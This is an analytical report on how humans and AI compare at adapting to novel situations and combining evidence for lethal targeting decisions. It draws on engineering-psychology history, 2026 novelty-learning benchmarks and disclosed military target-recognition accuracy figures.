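# Human versus machine performance in unfamiliar situations and in combining information for lethal decisions

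## What is being compared, and what would a fair comparison look like?

Armed forces use software to find possible targets, to recommend which of them to attack and, in some weapons, to attack without a person's approval. A common argument for keeping people in charge of these systems is that people can handle unfamiliar situations and combine evidence from many sources, whereas machines do well only on what resembles their training. If that claim is false, or true only of some tasks, human supervision needs a different justification or a different design. The claim is hard to test because much of the military evidence comes from officials' statements and press reports.

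Rob Solly and Daniel Tarshish, who founded a British decision-support consultancy, write in an undated article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) that AI helps in familiar and predictable combat. But in a situation unlike anything in its training, they write, an AI-piloted vehicle either freezes or carries on as if nothing were unusual. They imagine a drone boat packed with explosives, which software steers well across open sea but badly at a dam or in a crowded marina. They say trained and experienced people would adapt by drawing on mental models from many earlier encounters.

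Solly and Tarshish's main case is the fall of Mosul in 2014. US Central Command expected Iraqi forces to repel a few thousand ISIS fighters, but the Iraqi army's numbers included "ghost soldiers", men who took half their pay in return for never reporting for duty. Solly and Tarshish conclude that AI would not have prevented the disaster, because bad data misleads any algorithm. They are probably right, but the bad data also misled people, who presumably had the training and experience that are supposed to help them adapt. The case supports a warning about data, but it does not compare people with machines, and the article reports no test that does.

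### Fitts's list

The claim has a long history in engineering psychology. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951), ten psychologists led by Paul Fitts of Ohio State University considered which jobs in air traffic control should go to people. They listed six things people do better than machines: detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from a large long-term memory, reasoning inductively (from cases to a general rule) and exercising judgement. They listed five things machines do better: responding quickly and powerfully, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it completely, deducing and calculating, and doing many things at once.

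The group's reasons for the entries matter more than the entries themselves. On improvisation, the group argued that a machine will try only as many kinds of solution as its designer planned for. They linked judgement to memory, because an experienced controller facing an emergency not exactly like any other can draw on similar ones he has seen or heard about. On speed, they had measurements from an experiment in which researchers blindfolded and disoriented pilots, then showed them the instrument panel and asked them to level the aircraft. The pilots took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin moving the controls.

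Fitts and his co-authors qualified these claims. They wrote of "present-day machines", said that nobody could foresee what engineers might build later, and admitted that some of their statements were little better than informed opinion. Later readers often left out these qualifications. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, collected sixty years of criticism, much of which held that the list is static and out of date. By 2011 machine learning had given computers a form of inductive reasoning, and computers could recognise faces better than people under certain circumstances. Fitts himself, in 1962, called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading". De Winter and Dodou still defend the list as a good approximation of how automation proceeds, with engineers automating what machines do better and leaving the rest to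 people. This defence is limited for weapons because it describes how designers divide the work but leaves open whether people do their part well.

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (the acronym stands for "men are better at, machines are better at"), raised the more fundamental objection that such lists treat automation as a simple substitution, when it transforms the work and forces people to change their skills and routines. Someone who used to do a job is in a different position once they are watching a machine do it. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, had already pointed out that automating a process can add to the problems with its human operator, whom designers still leave responsible for abnormal conditions.

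Fitts's group warned in 1951 that people grow bored and inattentive during long inactive periods, and that nobody can take over intelligently in an emergency without having followed events up to then. They also proposed that machines should monitor people. Their report therefore contains both the standard argument for a human supervisor, that people can improvise when something unforeseen happens, and a strong reason to doubt that a passive supervisor will be ready to do so.

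### The steps of a lethal decision

A decision to kill involves several separate tasks. A person or machine has to detect an object, identify it, judge whether attacking it would be lawful, choose a weapon, carry out the attack and, if circumstances change, stop. Detecting means picking a shape out of clutter, and identifying means telling a rocket launcher from a crane lorry. Judging lawfulness requires facts that may not be in the picture, such as who is inside the building, whether soldiers are trying to surrender, and whether the likely harm to civilians is excessive for the military gain. The choice of weapon depends on blast and wall thickness. Stopping requires noticing a change and acting before impact. Fitts's pilots show that judgement may matter little at this last step, because a person who needs a second and a half to react cannot call off a weapon that lands one second after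 a child walks into view.

A result on one step therefore does not carry over to another. In 2021 General Mike Murray, then head of the US Army's modernisation command, gave the example of a gunner who had to score 90 percent on flash cards of vehicles to qualify for the seat. He said he could not imagine an algorithm failing to beat that, and that the human would still decide whether to fire. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a prize-winning essay for the US Naval Institute, Jatho and Kroll (2022) reply that the flash cards test only one part of the gunner's job. A person who recognises a target also works out why that part of the scene might be a target, and has a rough sense of how sure to be. The essay is an argument, not an experiment, and its flat statements about what AI cannot do predate the systems now in use, but its point about the flash cards still holds. The reverse is also true,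 since an officer's grasp of the law is no evidence that he can spot a camouflaged gun three kilometres away.

Errors also accumulate across the six steps. If each step is right 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, all six are right only about 74 percent of the time.

The kind of system depends on which steps the machine performs. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets from sensor data without further human action. Decision-support software gathers information and recommends targets or plans, while a person decides whether to attack. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. The US Department of Defense has had its own definition since 2012, when the Federation of American Scientists quoted it as covering a system that can "select and engage targets without further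 intervention by a human operator".

There is a dispute over where the weapon system begins and ends. In *Defining Autonomy*, a brief for the Washington think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande want the Pentagon to treat the whole software-run chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system in its own right. According to Small Wars Journal's *The drone is not the weapon. The software commanding it is* (2026), they reason that software which merges sensor feeds, assigns targets and sequences fire across hundreds of platforms already selects and engages targets in practice, whatever the munition does. On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum directed the secretary of defense to update the US definitions within 90 days.

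A comparison of abilities is safest when it states exactly what role the machine has. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, recommend stating whether a system advises, recommends or executes, because a criticism of one military system often fails to apply to another. The role also determines whose performance to measure, which is that of the person and the software together for decision support, and that of the weapon and the commander who judged in advance that the time and place suited it for an autonomous weapon.

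Human supervision can likewise mean either that a person must approve each attack beforehand or that a person watches the system and can stop it. If the supervisor is inattentive, overloaded or disconnected and does nothing, the attack doesn't happen under prior approval but goes ahead under monitoring. US policy, as the Department of Defense described it when reissuing its directive in 2023, requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that fits either arrangement. Researchers on shared control are wary of the monitoring role. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) describes the move from active controller to passive monitor as a problematic design choice, especially where society still holds that person responsible for the outcome.

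### Three kinds of novelty

"Unfamiliar", like "decision", is a loose term. A situation is unfamiliar when it differs, in appearance, rules or enemy behaviour, from anything in the training of the person or system facing it. For models that learn from data, engineers use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the training data and the data the model receives in use.

The mildest case is a change in appearance. A model that learned to recognize tanks from summer photographs has to identify them in snow, with improvised cages welded over the turrets, through a muddy lens. The correct label is still "tank", so the only question is whether the observer can still recognize one.

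When the rules change, the right decision changes even though the scene looks the same. For example, a ceasefire may begin at noon, a school may become a field hospital, or pickup trucks that carried fighters last week may carry families out of the city today. Perfect recognition of pickup trucks does not help here, because what a truck's presence indicates has changed. An officer can often learn of such a change from a single sentence of orders and adjust. Whether software can do the same depends on its design. An image classifier cannot take in the sentence, but a system built on a language model may be able to.

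An enemy may also create unfamiliar situations on purpose to exploit a weakness. Inflatable launchers with heaters inside are an old trick against human observers. Against software, an opponent can also use adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err. Jatho and Kroll report that some researchers think this weakness may be unavoidable in current methods. But people have fallen for camouflage for as long as armies have used it. A test that includes only tricks designed for machines will therefore make people look better than they are, and a test with only old-fashioned decoys may do the same for machines.

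### Combining evidence, and knowing how far to trust it

The other half of the claim for people is about information fusion, which means combining evidence from several sources, such as radar, imagery, intercepts and reports, into one judgement. Software already does some of this. Wood and colleagues describe Palantir's MetaConstellation, which combines data from satellites, radar, acoustic detectors, ship-tracking signals and social media posts. Knowing how the sources relate is harder than collecting them. Suppose the odds are one to ten that a building is a command post, and two reports arrive, each four times as likely if the building is a command post as if it is not. If the reports are independent, the odds rise sixteenfold and the probability reaches about 62 percent. If the second report merely repeats the first, the odds rise only fourfold and the probability is about 29 percent,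 so a person or program that misses the repetition will be about twice as confident as the evidence justifies.

A fair comparison should also measure calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches actual accuracy. If a system is calibrated, the answers it gives at 90 percent confidence are right 90 percent of the time. Calibration is separate from accuracy. A system that is right 70 percent of the time and reports 70 percent confidence is calibrated, and a supervisor knows to check its answers. A system that is right 95 percent of the time but always reports near-certainty is more accurate, but its stated confidence doesn't help the supervisor find the wrong answers.

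Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what it fails to flag. Jatho and Kroll illustrate it with a hypothetical targeting system that is right 98 percent of the time on test scenarios where a trained person is right 88 percent of the time. An operator under fire might not question the system, since deferring to it seems sensible on average. But the operator can't tell from the average whether this is one of the 2 percent of cases in which the system is wrong. Experiments are needed to measure how often people actually defer.

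### What a fair test needs

In 1951, Fitts's group called for measures of human performance that would allow a meaningful comparison with particular machines. In a fair comparison, the person and the machine should do the same task with the same information in the same time. This condition is easy to violate, for example when an analyst has watched a street for a week and a model receives one still image, or when a model answers in a tenth of a second and a person has ten minutes. Sometimes the inequality reflects actual use, because the weapon in service would have only the still image. The result then describes the two arrangements and provides little evidence about the abilities of people and machines in general.

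A fair comparison also needs a known right answer, which is rarely available in war. After a strike, the attacker's own records are a poor basis for judging whether the decision was correct. *Lessons From Mosul and Raqqa* (2024), by the US defence research organisation CNA, describes cases in which outside reports of civilian deaths surprised the US-led coalition. Exercises and laboratory tests avoid this problem by setting the right answer in advance, but they are somewhat less realistic.

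The person in the comparison should be typical. Fitts's group wanted to know how much individuals vary, which matters because comparing a machine with the best analyst in the building doesn't show how it compares with the one on duty at four in the morning. Likewise, the machine should be the version that troops will have, tested in the weather they will use it in.

Finally, a fair comparison counts false alarms and misses separately. Officials have given single accuracy figures for military systems, including Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding objects in imagery. A single figure can hide how many of the errors are false alarms, the kind that kills civilians. In an invented case, 1,000 vehicles pass a checkpoint, 50 of them military and 950 civilian.

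| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles correctly flagged | 30 | 48 |
| Military vehicles missed | 20 | 2 |
| Civilian vehicles wrongly flagged | 10 | 28 |
| Overall accuracy | 97% | 97% |

Both systems make 30 mistakes. If troops fire on every flagged vehicle, they destroy 28 civilian vehicles with System B and 10 with System A. A program that labelled every vehicle civilian would score 95 percent and never find a target. Most of what a sensor detects in a populated area is civilian, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms while barely changing the overall score.

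Separate counts still cover only the objects that the test scores. In March 2017 a coalition airstrike on a building in Mosul killed 105 civilians, and CNA notes that the planners did not know any civilians were there. If that building had been used in a target-recognition test, correctly labeling a fighter would have counted as a success, and the 105 civilians would have appeared in neither count.

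## Do people still learn unfamiliar tasks better than AI?

Researchers often test adaptation with games whose rules the player doesn't know at the start. These games meet two conditions for a fair comparison because they have a known right answer and give people and AI the same task. In 2023 people clearly did better than AI in these tests. By late 2026 the best AI models had overtaken ordinary players in some tests, but in others the best model still lost games that at least one person had won.

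### Changing a game partway through

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, launched SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty), a programme to develop systems that adapt when something unforeseen happens. The programme defined a novelty as a situation that violates an assumption, stated or unstated, in a system's model of the world. Its working group sorted novelties into eight levels: objects, agents, actions, interactions, relations, environments, goals and events.

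*NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) turned this scheme into a test based on a research copy of Angry Birds, a game in which the player shoots birds from a slingshot to destroy pigs. The test has one novelty for each of the scheme's eight levels. For example, a block appears in a new colour (objects), gravity pulls upwards (environments), or a patch of turbulent air that used to push things up now pushes them down (goals). Each novelty is paired with five physical situations, such as rolling and falling, which makes 40 combinations.

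A trial begins with ordinary levels. After a random number of them, every remaining level contains the novelty, and the old way of solving the level no longer works. The program carries nothing over from one trial to the next.

Gamage and colleagues measure detection in two ways. The first is the share of trials in which the program reports a novelty after the switch and never before it, so a program that constantly reports a novelty scores zero. The second is the average number of changed levels the program takes to report the change. For adaptation, they measure the pass rate over all the changed levels and the pass rate over only the last few. If a program fails the first five of twenty changed levels and passes the rest, its overall rate is 75 percent, but its rate over the last ten is 100 percent. For a weapon, the overall rate would matter more, since the five failures could be five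 attacks on the wrong target.

People did far better than all eleven programs, of which three followed hand-written rules, seven could learn and one shot at random. Some programs that were good at the ordinary levels became much worse after the change, and those that adapted usually did so more slowly than people, even though the researchers told the learning programs when the novelty appeared. But the learning programs had trained only on the ordinary version of the task, whereas the human players had lived with gravity and wind all their lives. *NovPhy* is good evidence about the narrow learning systems of 2023, but limited evidence about systems that start with broad knowledge.

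### Games without instructions

Most of the 2026 tests use large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and often images. To play a game, a model needs a harness, software that shows it the state of the game, carries out its moves and determines what it can remember from one move to the next.

Early in 2026, AI models were still very poor at learning unfamiliar tasks. For their February paper, *AI GAMESTORE*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted 100 popular phone and computer games and recruited 106 people online to play ten games each, for two minutes per game. The best of seven models averaged 8.5 percent of the median person's score across all the games. On 30 to 40 percent of the games, the models scored less than 1 percent of the median. They did worst on games that required memory, planning or working out how the game's world behaved.

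Both the models and the people had advantages. The models received a description of each game, and the game paused every second while they chose their moves, so they took 12 to 18 times as long as people. The people had probably played similar games before, since the originals came from the top of the Apple and Steam charts. The models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which their makers have since replaced several times, so 8.5 percent can't be treated as the current gap.

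A month later, the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a test that comes without instructions. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells, has a handful of keys and can sometimes click on a cell, but isn't told what the keys do or what counts as winning. The designers avoided words, numbers and recognisable pictures so that players can rely only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine what players learned in the earlier ones. The foundation has made 25 of the 135 games public and keeps the rest private so that developers cannot prepare for them.

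The score depends on how many actions a player needs to finish a level, compared with a human baseline:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)², up to a cap

If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 scores 25 percent for the level, and one that takes 100 scores 1 percent. Unfinished levels score zero, and later levels count for more. The best model at release, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 percent.

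By September the results had changed. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, reports two scores for the new model on the same set of private games, 62.7 percent with the Standard harness and 99.9 percent with a Provider Adapter harness. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. The choice of harness affected the score more than the amount of reasoning did. With the reasoning setting at "none", Astra still scored 96.7 percent through the adapter.

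Only the 62.7 percent is comparable with the 0.50 percent from March, because at release the models also had only their own visible replies to work from. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many outlets, TNW included, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with 7.8 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the Standard harness. Part of that apparent leap came from the change of harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already argued that retained reasoning and condensed history tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's results. OpenAI has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra show an effect in the same direction.

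The higher score still matters for a comparison with people. Human players remember what they were thinking a move ago, so the adapter arguably gives the model something they already had. ARC Prize thinks a truly general AI should manage with the Standard harness too. Both positions seem reasonable. The 62.7 percent score measures progress since March, while the 99.9 percent score shows what the model can do with its working memory intact. In an adapter run, Astra also needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines.

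*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reported the newest result in November. An agent with a purpose-built harness cleared 143 of the 183 levels in the public games, and it matched or beat the human baseline on 66 percent of the levels it cleared. But the public games are easier and a designer can study them beforehand, so ARC Prize keeps such scores off its official leaderboard. Astra's figures may also be out of date. By the end of November, a Chinese technology site's weekly model ranking, IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), listed GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon, but it ranks models by users' votes, which don't measure how well a model learns a new game.

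### Finding the rules and using them

To do well in an unfamiliar game, a player has to discover how it works and then plan with that knowledge. In *DiG-bench*, Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these abilities. They wrote 70 games, each displayed as a short string of text so that a language model doesn't have to interpret a picture. In one game, lilies grow only on the graves of roses. In another, the player learns to build a bridge by activating a certain letter, then meets a barrier too wide for it. To cross, the player has to stand on a particular symbol, which makes the bridge three times as long. Many of the games include a sandbox where the player can experiment without using up the level's allowed steps.

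Claude Opus 5 won 50 of the 70 games, the most of any model, and the weakest model won one. For each game, at least one person won at the first attempt. Battleday and colleagues also tested several models in more elaborate harnesses, with extra software, on the 20 hardest games. Where they could compare the same model with and without the extra software, the model did no better with it.

In one experiment, an older model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, won 18 games on its own. When the researchers gave it a short description of how each game worked and what counted as winning, but no advice on strategy, it won 69. In the remaining game, it cleared seven of the eight levels, up from two. It also almost stopped using the sandbox, as one would expect if it had been experimenting mainly to find the rules.

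This suggests that finding the rules is harder for the model than applying them. If poor planning or memory had been the main obstacle, a description of the rules would have helped much less. The step counts also fit this reading. On levels that both Gemini and people beat, Gemini averaged 46 steps and people averaged 49. ARC Prize similarly noticed that once a leading model has learned how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do.

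However, the experiment tested only one model, mostly with a single run per game, and did not give the rules to a group of people. People might have improved just as much, in which case the result would reflect the games more than a weakness specific to machines. Opus 5's 50 wins without the rules also show that newer models can work out a good deal on their own.

These results make it more plausible that military software built on a language model could apply a new rule, such as a ceasefire, once a commander has put it into words. An unannounced change is harder to handle because someone or something must first notice that the old rule has stopped working, and the evidence that machines can do this is weaker.

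Some of the early failures on ARC-AGI-3 may have had little to do with learning. Battleday and colleagues translated five of its public games into text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40 percent on the official test at release, cleared every level in about as many steps as people. They attribute part of the benchmark's difficulty to vision, and *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* likewise treats perception as a bigger obstacle than planning. The ARC Prize Foundation disagrees, reporting in *ARC-AGI-3* that Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game with a harness from Duke University. It concludes that perception wasn't what held the models back. But the harness let the model run code on the record of the game, which may have helped it make sense of the grid, so the experiment doesn't rule out perception as the obstacle. Either way, the same model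 can look helpless or competent depending on the form in which it receives information, which in a weapon would be the sensor feed.

### How people and models explore

Most of the tests so far give the player one try at each game. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) measures learning over repeated attempts at 20 text games, whose hidden rules often contradict common sense. In an office game, for example, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted, while working hard doesn't. Players had five attempts at most games and ten at the five hardest. A score of 100 is the best possible score or an estimate of it.

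The best student in each game reached a peak of 84.3 on average, and the five best averaged 75.1. Claude Opus 5 reached 81.8 in Claude Code, a harness made by its developer, and the newer Opus 5.5 reached 80.1 in OpenCode, a generic harness. As with ARC-AGI-3, scores depended heavily on the harness. Opus 5 scored only 74.5 in OpenCode, and GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 57.0 to 74.3 when the researchers moved it from OpenCode to OpenAI's own Codex.

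Li and colleagues think the best students did well because they explored more. The sequences of actions in two consecutive attempts had an average similarity of 0.54 for students and 0.66 for agents, where 1 means identical. After an attempt that went worse than the one before, students set a personal best on the next try 33 percent of the time, and agents 22 percent.

These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. The 33 percent is 13 of 39 cases, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The comparison was between the top three students in each game and six versions of Opus 5 with different kinds of memory. One version kept nothing from earlier attempts, so it had little basis for changing its approach. The two agents that came closest to the best students, Opus 5 in Claude Code and Opus 5.5 in OpenCode, weren't included.

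The records of individual games are better evidence of what can go wrong. In a game about making gems, after failing once to combine two valuable stones, Opus 5 wrote itself a rule never to combine stones of that grade. It kept repeating a plan worth 426 points when 791 were possible.

People had the opposite trouble in a game about predicting a machine's behaviour. The two highest-scoring students tested the machine dozens of times in their early attempts and hardly at all in later ones. Opus 5 wrote programs to find a rule that fitted its observations and check whether any other rule also fitted, and it scored 100 twice in a row. The students weren't allowed to use code, so the comparison partly reflects the difference in tools.

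Li and colleagues also varied the characters and layouts between attempts while keeping the rules the same. Claude Sonnet 5's gain per attempt fell from 4.90 points on an unchanging game to 2.23. Opus 5's fell much less, from 4.10 to 3.51. Weaker agents sometimes remembered what had worked but not why, for instance choosing the same position on a menu after the menu had changed.

### Who the human players were

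So far, these comparisons have mostly used the best player, or anyone who succeeded, as the human baseline. Neither represents a typical operator, and the results look quite different for an average person.

The ARC Prize Foundation says that people can solve 100 percent of its games. Roughly ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level, revising or dropping those that were too hard. The figure would therefore be 100 percent even if most people failed. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists results for the 25 public games, which add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 first attempts, or about 42 percent. All ten people who tried one game solved it, while only two of fourteen solved another. The private games, on which Astra earned its scores, are harder.

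The efficiency baseline also excludes people who got stuck, because the foundation takes the median number of actions among those who completed each level. On the last level of a hard game, that median may come from just two people. A forum user called momom2 describes the headline contrast between people and AI as "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose their measures to get the result they wanted.

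This complaint about the 100 percent is largely fair, but it doesn't explain the models' failure in March. The foundation stops a model once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. A model that finished every level just within that limit would still score about 4 percent overall. Opus 4.6 scored 0.50 percent, so it must have left most levels unfinished.

The 42 percent figure may also understate what people can do. Players had up to 30 minutes per game, but the median failed attempt lasted only 5.9 minutes, so many seem to have given up early. They earned an extra five dollars for each game they solved, but someone with lives at stake would presumably try for longer.

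The other tests have similar problems. Li and colleagues took the best of 21 to 30 students on each game, but averaged each agent's score over three runs. The best of 25 runs by Opus 5.5 would surely beat its average too. When they include every eligible student, the human peak falls from 84.3 to 43.6, below every agent they tested except GPT-5 Mini in OpenCode. Battleday and colleagues recruited players through personal contacts, academics and puzzle-solving communities, and used the results only to confirm that the games were winnable. Their results show that a capable, motivated person can work out the rules, sometimes after more than an hour with pen and paper, but not how often people succeed.

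| Test | People | Human result usually quoted | Result for an ordinary participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Members of the public, about ten per game | Every game solved by someone | 42% of first attempts succeeded (public games) |
| DiG-bench | Puzzle solvers, academics, personal contacts | Every game won by someone | Not reported |
| Learn2Play Bench | 21–30 college students per game | 84.3 (best student in each game) | 43.6 |
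| AI GameStore | 106 people recruited online | 100 (median player) | 100 |

AI GameStore has the most representative baseline of the four because it uses the median of everyone who played a game. "Human level" can have two meanings even within one paper. *VISTA* (2026), which tests a visual harness on several benchmarks, uses that median for AI GameStore, but for ARC-AGI-3 it uses the median of only those who finished the level.

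The average person no longer learns unfamiliar games better than the best current model on Learn2Play Bench, and very probably no longer does on ARC-AGI-3, where Astra cleared almost everything through the adapter. Nobody knows whether the same is true on DiG-bench. In AI GameStore, people were far ahead of the models tested, but those models are now old. Soldiers who operate targeting consoles aren't average members of the public, because armies select and train them. Some will be as capable as the best students, but not everyone on duty will be.

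### What the games leave out

None of the players was in danger. Fear and exhaustion could impair a person's ability to learn, but these tests didn't measure by how much. A model has no fear, but in combat it might have to work with damaged sensors or a broken data link, which the games didn't test either.

There was also little time pressure. In ARC-AGI-3, nothing moves until the player acts. AI GameStore ran in real time for people, but the researchers paused it for the models because they would otherwise have been far too slow. Working out new rules in twenty minutes may be valuable to a headquarters planning tomorrow's operations, but it doesn't help someone who has four seconds to stop an attack.

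The games also let players restart a level, lose a life or come back for a fifth attempt, and much of what players learn comes from failing. On *Learn2Play Bench*, a large part of the performance of both people and machines came from later attempts. For a lethal decision, the first attempt is the one that counts, and feedback may be slow or wrong, which would make both perform worse.

The most important thing these games leave out is probably an enemy. Their hidden rules are there for the player to find, and they stay fixed while the player looks for them. ARC Prize says that its games are deterministic and closed-ended and do not represent the complexity of the real world. An opponent in war would try to learn what a system has learned and then exploit it. An agent that gives up on a whole class of actions after one failure, as Opus 5 did with the gems, might be easy to mislead with one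 staged failure. These experiments can't show whether people or machines are easier to fool.

The machines in the 2026 tests are language-model agents running in data centres. Astra's best run with the Standard harness cost $26,098 for 55 games, or about $475 per game. Planning software at a headquarters could perhaps use such a model. A small drone or munition usually has to rely on a modest processor, possibly with no network connection, and the program that picks out its targets is probably more like the narrow learners of *NovPhy* than like Astra.

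## What happens to target recognition when conditions change?

The games required players to learn new rules, whereas the challenge in target recognition is mostly changes in appearance. The few accuracy figures from the US military show people doing better than machines, but they are old and omit much of the information needed for a fair comparison. In laboratory tests on distorted photographs, the best models had roughly caught up with people by 2021 and were often ahead by 2025.

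### Why an image classifier fails

An image classifier is a program that gives each picture a label from a fixed list. Developers train it on thousands of labelled pictures, using an algorithm that adjusts the model's internal settings until its answers mostly match the labels. The labels don't specify which parts of a picture matter, so the model relies on whatever predicts the label in those pictures. If most of the missile launchers in the training set stand on sand, the model treats sand as evidence of a launcher. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut. Testing the model on more pictures from the same desert won't expose the shortcut, because sand predicts launchers there too.

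Targets become harder to recognise when the features used to identify them change. From the side, a launcher has a row of wheels and a long tube, but from directly above it is a rectangle that could be a lorry. Snow can cover the sand around it. A camouflage net breaks up its outline and gives it the texture of a bush, which may matter more to a model than to a person. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) used pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. People went by shape more consistently than the models did.

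This kind of distribution shift is called covariate shift. The probability of encountering a given picture X, written P(X), changes, but the probability that a label Y is correct for that picture, written P(Y|X), stays the same. "Launcher" would have been the correct label for a photograph of a snow-covered launcher during training too, but the training set contained few or no such photographs. The model learned a good approximation of P(Y|X) only for the kinds of picture in its training set, and it has to extrapolate for any others.

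The model's confidence need not fall when this happens. A typical classifier computes a score for each label and converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100:

confidence in a label = e^(score of that label) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all labels

Suppose a familiar picture scores 6 for "launcher", 3 for "lorry" and 1 for "tank". The formula gives about 95 percent confidence in "launcher". An unfamiliar picture might match every label less well, with each score five points lower, at 1, −2 and −4. The confidence would still be about 95 percent, because the formula depends only on the differences between the scores, not on how closely the picture resembles anything in the training set. Confidence often does drop on unfamiliar pictures, but it may drop much less than accuracy, which is a problem for any plan to call in a person when confidence is low.

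### What the US military has disclosed

An experimental US Air Force targeting program failed in 2021 when its sensor data changed. It had learned from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, and then received data from another sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. It reported 90 percent confidence but was right about 25 percent of the time. Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, described the test to Defense One (*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*).

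Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the angle. Military Times later described the 25 percent as accuracy "in real conditions", but Defense One's account describes only a test with a different sensor. Neither account mentions people taking the same test. The case is an official's anecdote about a prototype that is now five years old. It is good evidence that a model can be badly wrong and very confident at once, but it doesn't show how often this happens in current systems.

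The most quoted comparison of people with a military recognition system concerns the Pentagon's Maven programme and comes from a 2024 Bloomberg report. According to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of that report by the education company DeepLearning.AI, Maven identified objects successfully about 60 percent of the time in tests, while human analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps did so 84 percent of the time. The summary adds that the training data emphasised deserts and that Maven did worse elsewhere. Military Times attributes the same two figures to Pentagon data and reports that Maven's rate was below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility.

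Neither account gives a figure for people in bad weather. Comparing Maven's 30 percent with the analysts' 84 would be a mistake, because fog and cloud hide things from people too. The analysts would keep most of their lead if bad weather cut their rate to 50 percent, but they would fall behind Maven if it dropped to 25.

It is also unclear from the accounts what "identified" means. Maven may have found 60 of every 100 tanks in the images and missed the other 40. Or it may have correctly labeled 60 of every 100 objects it flagged, in which case someone might attack the other 40 by mistake. The accounts don't give the amount of time the analysts had, either.

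According to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's 2026 book *Project Maven*, models with a 70 percent success rate in Afghanistan fell to 30 percent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The algorithms also had trouble with snow in Ukraine and with Russian tanks whose turrets had blown off. The models may have learned the background along with the people, which would explain the drop in the Philippines. But US forces left Afghanistan in 2021, so the comparison presumably involves early models.

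No newer accuracy figure for Maven seems to be public. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over Maven's imagery work in 2023, claims "high accuracy" in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* but gives no number. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reports that the agency has written formal evaluation criteria and accredited two models, one of them Maven's. That is some reason to think the agency now tests its models more carefully, but outsiders can't tell how well the models performed.

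### People and models on distorted photographs

Early automatic target recognition was very sensitive to weather, lighting and terrain. According to SCSP's *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026), this strengthened the belief that only human analysts could reliably interpret complex scenes. Laboratory experiments can test that belief more fairly than the military figures can, because people and models get the same pictures.

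Geirhos and colleagues tested 90 people and 52 models on 17 sets of altered images, including sketches, silhouettes and photographs with added noise or blur. People gave 85,120 answers, each time choosing among 16 everyday categories such as chair, dog and airplane. The best models were more accurate than people on most of the sets. Larger training sets helped more than newer designs, and one of the strongest models was trained on 940 million images.

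However, people saw each picture for only a fifth of a second, followed by a pattern that limited further processing by the brain. The researchers did this because most of the models also process a picture in a single pass. The models therefore beat people who had only a glance at each picture, which is a reasonable comparison for a gunner under fire but not for an analyst at a desk.

Models trained on huge collections of web images may do well on blurred and grainy photographs simply because they saw plenty of them in training. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) therefore invented six distortions that hardly ever occur online. One rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of small unrelated pictures, another cuts it into bent vertical lines, and a third covers it with stickers. They tested 58 models and 19 university students, who had 2.5 seconds to look at each picture and 2 seconds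 to answer.

These results compare the best person with the best model on each distortion. The two did about equally well on mosaics, vertical lines and "glitched" images, though people beat every model at the highest setting for vertical lines. The best model was far ahead when stickers or geometric shapes covered the object, or when a checkerboard pattern of light and dark lay over it. A few years earlier, people had done much better than models on similar images.

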